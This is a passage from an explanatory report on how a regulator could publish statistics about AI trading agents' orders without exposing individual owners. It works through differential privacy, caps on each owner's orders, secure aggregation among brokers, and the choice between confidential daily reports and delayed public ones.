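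chance of the result with an owner's data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without it

The condition must also hold in reverse. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. When ε is 1, including an owner can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. This limit holds even if an attacker already knows every other owner's orders.

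The amount of noise depends on how much one owner could change the total. Without a limit on each owner's orders, no finite amount would be enough. Suppose the regulator counts at most 1,000 orders per owner and draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a sharp peak there. The standard deviation of the noise is:

√2 × 1,000 / 1 ≈ 1,414 orders

This is 0.8% of the 180,000 total but 47% of the family offices' 3,000 orders. About one week in 40, the noise would make the published figure for family offices negative.

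The noise does defeat the attack on the newcomer, because the difference between two weekly figures would have noise with a standard deviation of 2,000 orders, which would hide a change of 940.

The cap on each owner is more damaging because it hides the largest operators, so a report meant to detect large fleets can't use capped totals. The top four owners' 16,200 orders would count as 4,000, and their share of the total would fall from 9% to 2.4%. A firm whose fleet placed 50,000 orders would look no bigger than one that placed 1,000.

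Raising the cap to 5,400 would include all of the largest owner's orders. But the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 7,600 orders, more than twice the family offices' total. The regulator would also have to choose the cap without revealing the largest owner's size.

The cap could come from a noisy estimate based on the data, as in the tests on US incomes in *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026). The estimated cap cut off some personal incomes in 97% of simulation runs, which biased the results but reduced the noise they needed.

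Publishing every week also makes the privacy losses add up. By the simplest rule, 52 reports with ε at 1 could have a combined ε as high as 52 for an owner who trades every week, which is hardly any protection. To keep the year's total at 1, the regulator would have to divide it among the reports. The noise in each weekly total would then have a standard deviation of about 73,500 orders, or 41% of that total.

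A monthly report with a proportionally higher cap would have the same amount of noise on a total more than four times as large, reducing the error to about 9%. More sophisticated accounting can reduce the noise further, but frequent reports will still need more noise or weaker protection. Charest and Drechsler note that there is little agreement on what value of ε is acceptable.

Official statistics have the same problem with very large businesses. Webb and colleagues point out that enough noise to hide Disneyland Resort, with its 36,000 employees, would make the region's employment figures meaningless.

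One solution is to give large participants less protection. In an example from *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023), a business with 150 employees has three times the privacy loss of one with 50. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes protection that weakens more gradually as businesses get bigger.

Webb and colleagues object that it is hard to justify giving some businesses strictly weaker guarantees than others. They propose hiding a business's exact size instead of its presence, since everyone knows that the big ones exist. Their preferred method uses square roots to set the range within which readers should struggle to tell one value from another. With the width set at 5, the ranges would be:

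| Owner's actual orders | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (10 ± 5)² | 25 to 225 |
| 5,400 | (73.5 ± 5)² | About 4,700 to 6,200 |

The small owner gets much more uncertainty relative to its size, while the large owner still looks large. This seems to suit agents better than a hard cap. A regulator wants the public to know that a huge fleet exists, but the owner may reasonably want to keep its exact activity secret.

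AI developers face an additional difficulty when their statistics include written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) describes the protections in Anthropic's Clio as heuristic, meaning they have no formal guarantee. It studies how to produce similar conversation summaries with differential privacy.

### Adding up firms' data without pooling it

Adding noise to the published report protects owners, but someone still has to collect the data behind it. Secure computation lets firms calculate a total without showing their own figures to one another or to a regulator.

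Suppose three brokers want to add up their agent orders. Each adds a large random number to its figure, then sends the masked figure to one organization and the random number to another:

| Broker | Actual orders | Random number | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 512,338 | 602,338 |
| B | 60,000 | 847,105 | 907,105 |
| C | 30,000 | 290,664 | 320,664 |
| Total | 180,000 | 1,650,107 | 1,830,107 |

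The second organization adds up the random numbers and sends only their total to the first. The first organization subtracts that total from the sum of the masked figures and gets 180,000, without seeing any broker's real figure.

Employers in Greater Boston have used a system like this for most of a decade to measure pay gaps, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. The university receives the masked pay totals, and an independent third party receives the random numbers. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the 2025 results covered 125,000 employees at 101 organizations. Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a statewide platform, and a new state law requires employers with at least 100 employees to submit wage data.

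*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) describes a version that doesn't need outside organizations. Every pair of firms exchanges random numbers. Each firm adds the numbers it receives to its own figure and subtracts the ones it sends, so the random numbers cancel out when the firms' results are added together. In a demonstration with public data on real estate loans at Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, the method gave the correct totals.

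Running the protocol twice can also produce an index of concentration among the firms, but not the top four owners' share of agent orders. If Lakeshore Capital runs 40 agents through four brokers, a simple sum can't show that the agents have the same owner, and adding up each broker's number of owners would count Lakeshore four times. The brokers would need a more complex protocol to match customers without revealing them.

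Secure computation doesn't check whether the figures are true. Abbe and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to lie when nobody can see their individual data. This is plausible for firms worried about competitors, but an owner who wants a fleet to look small would still have a reason to understate its size. Their mathematical guarantee holds only if firms follow the protocol and don't collude. In the Boston design, the two organizations could work out every employer's figures if they combined the data they received.

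The method protects the inputs but doesn't limit what a reader can infer from the result. If only two brokers take part, each can subtract its own orders from the total to find the other's. A published report would therefore also need noise or suppression.

Brokers already send all their stock orders to the audit trail, so regulators have little need for secure computation there. It could be much more useful for websites or AI developers that don't want to share data with competitors or foreign governments. The software company Cybernetica has tested a small prototype for Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The prototype combines confidential data from organizations in different countries without the organizations exchanging it.

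### Confidential now or public later

A regulator could receive the report on agents every day in confidence, publish a less detailed version four weeks later, or do both:

| | Confidential and daily | Public, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Exact orders, with a code for each owner | Noisy totals for broad groups |
| Main threat to privacy | A leak, or misuse by officials | Subtraction and comparison with other reports |
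| Main threat to liquidity | Small unless the data leaks | Traders can exploit agents' lasting habits |
| Who can respond | The regulator | Owners, brokers, researchers and the regulator |

The confidential version can be much more accurate because the regulator doesn't need to add noise or merge categories. It also puts the more sensitive records in one place. A leaked list of an owner's orders could reveal an investment strategy or, for an ordinary person, a sudden need for money.

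A delay protects liquidity much better than it protects privacy. Nobody can trade ahead of a finished order, although a delay doesn't hide lasting habits. But subtraction works just as well on old figures as on new ones, so the public version needs noise or suppression no matter how late it is published.

Publication may also improve liquidity, as it did when US mutual funds had to publish their holdings more often. Those reports named the funds and listed their holdings, so anonymous totals for agents could have a quite different effect, which nobody has measured. A regulator could test it by publishing the totals for some randomly chosen stocks before others, then comparing trading costs.

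Some of the report's headline figures need more protection than others. The top two models' share combines orders from tens of thousands of owners, so publishing it promptly would reveal little about any one of them. Publishing it would also give owners a reason to ask what would happen to their agents if Model X failed. The top four owners' share reveals more, because each of the four could subtract its own orders and learn the combined total of the other three.
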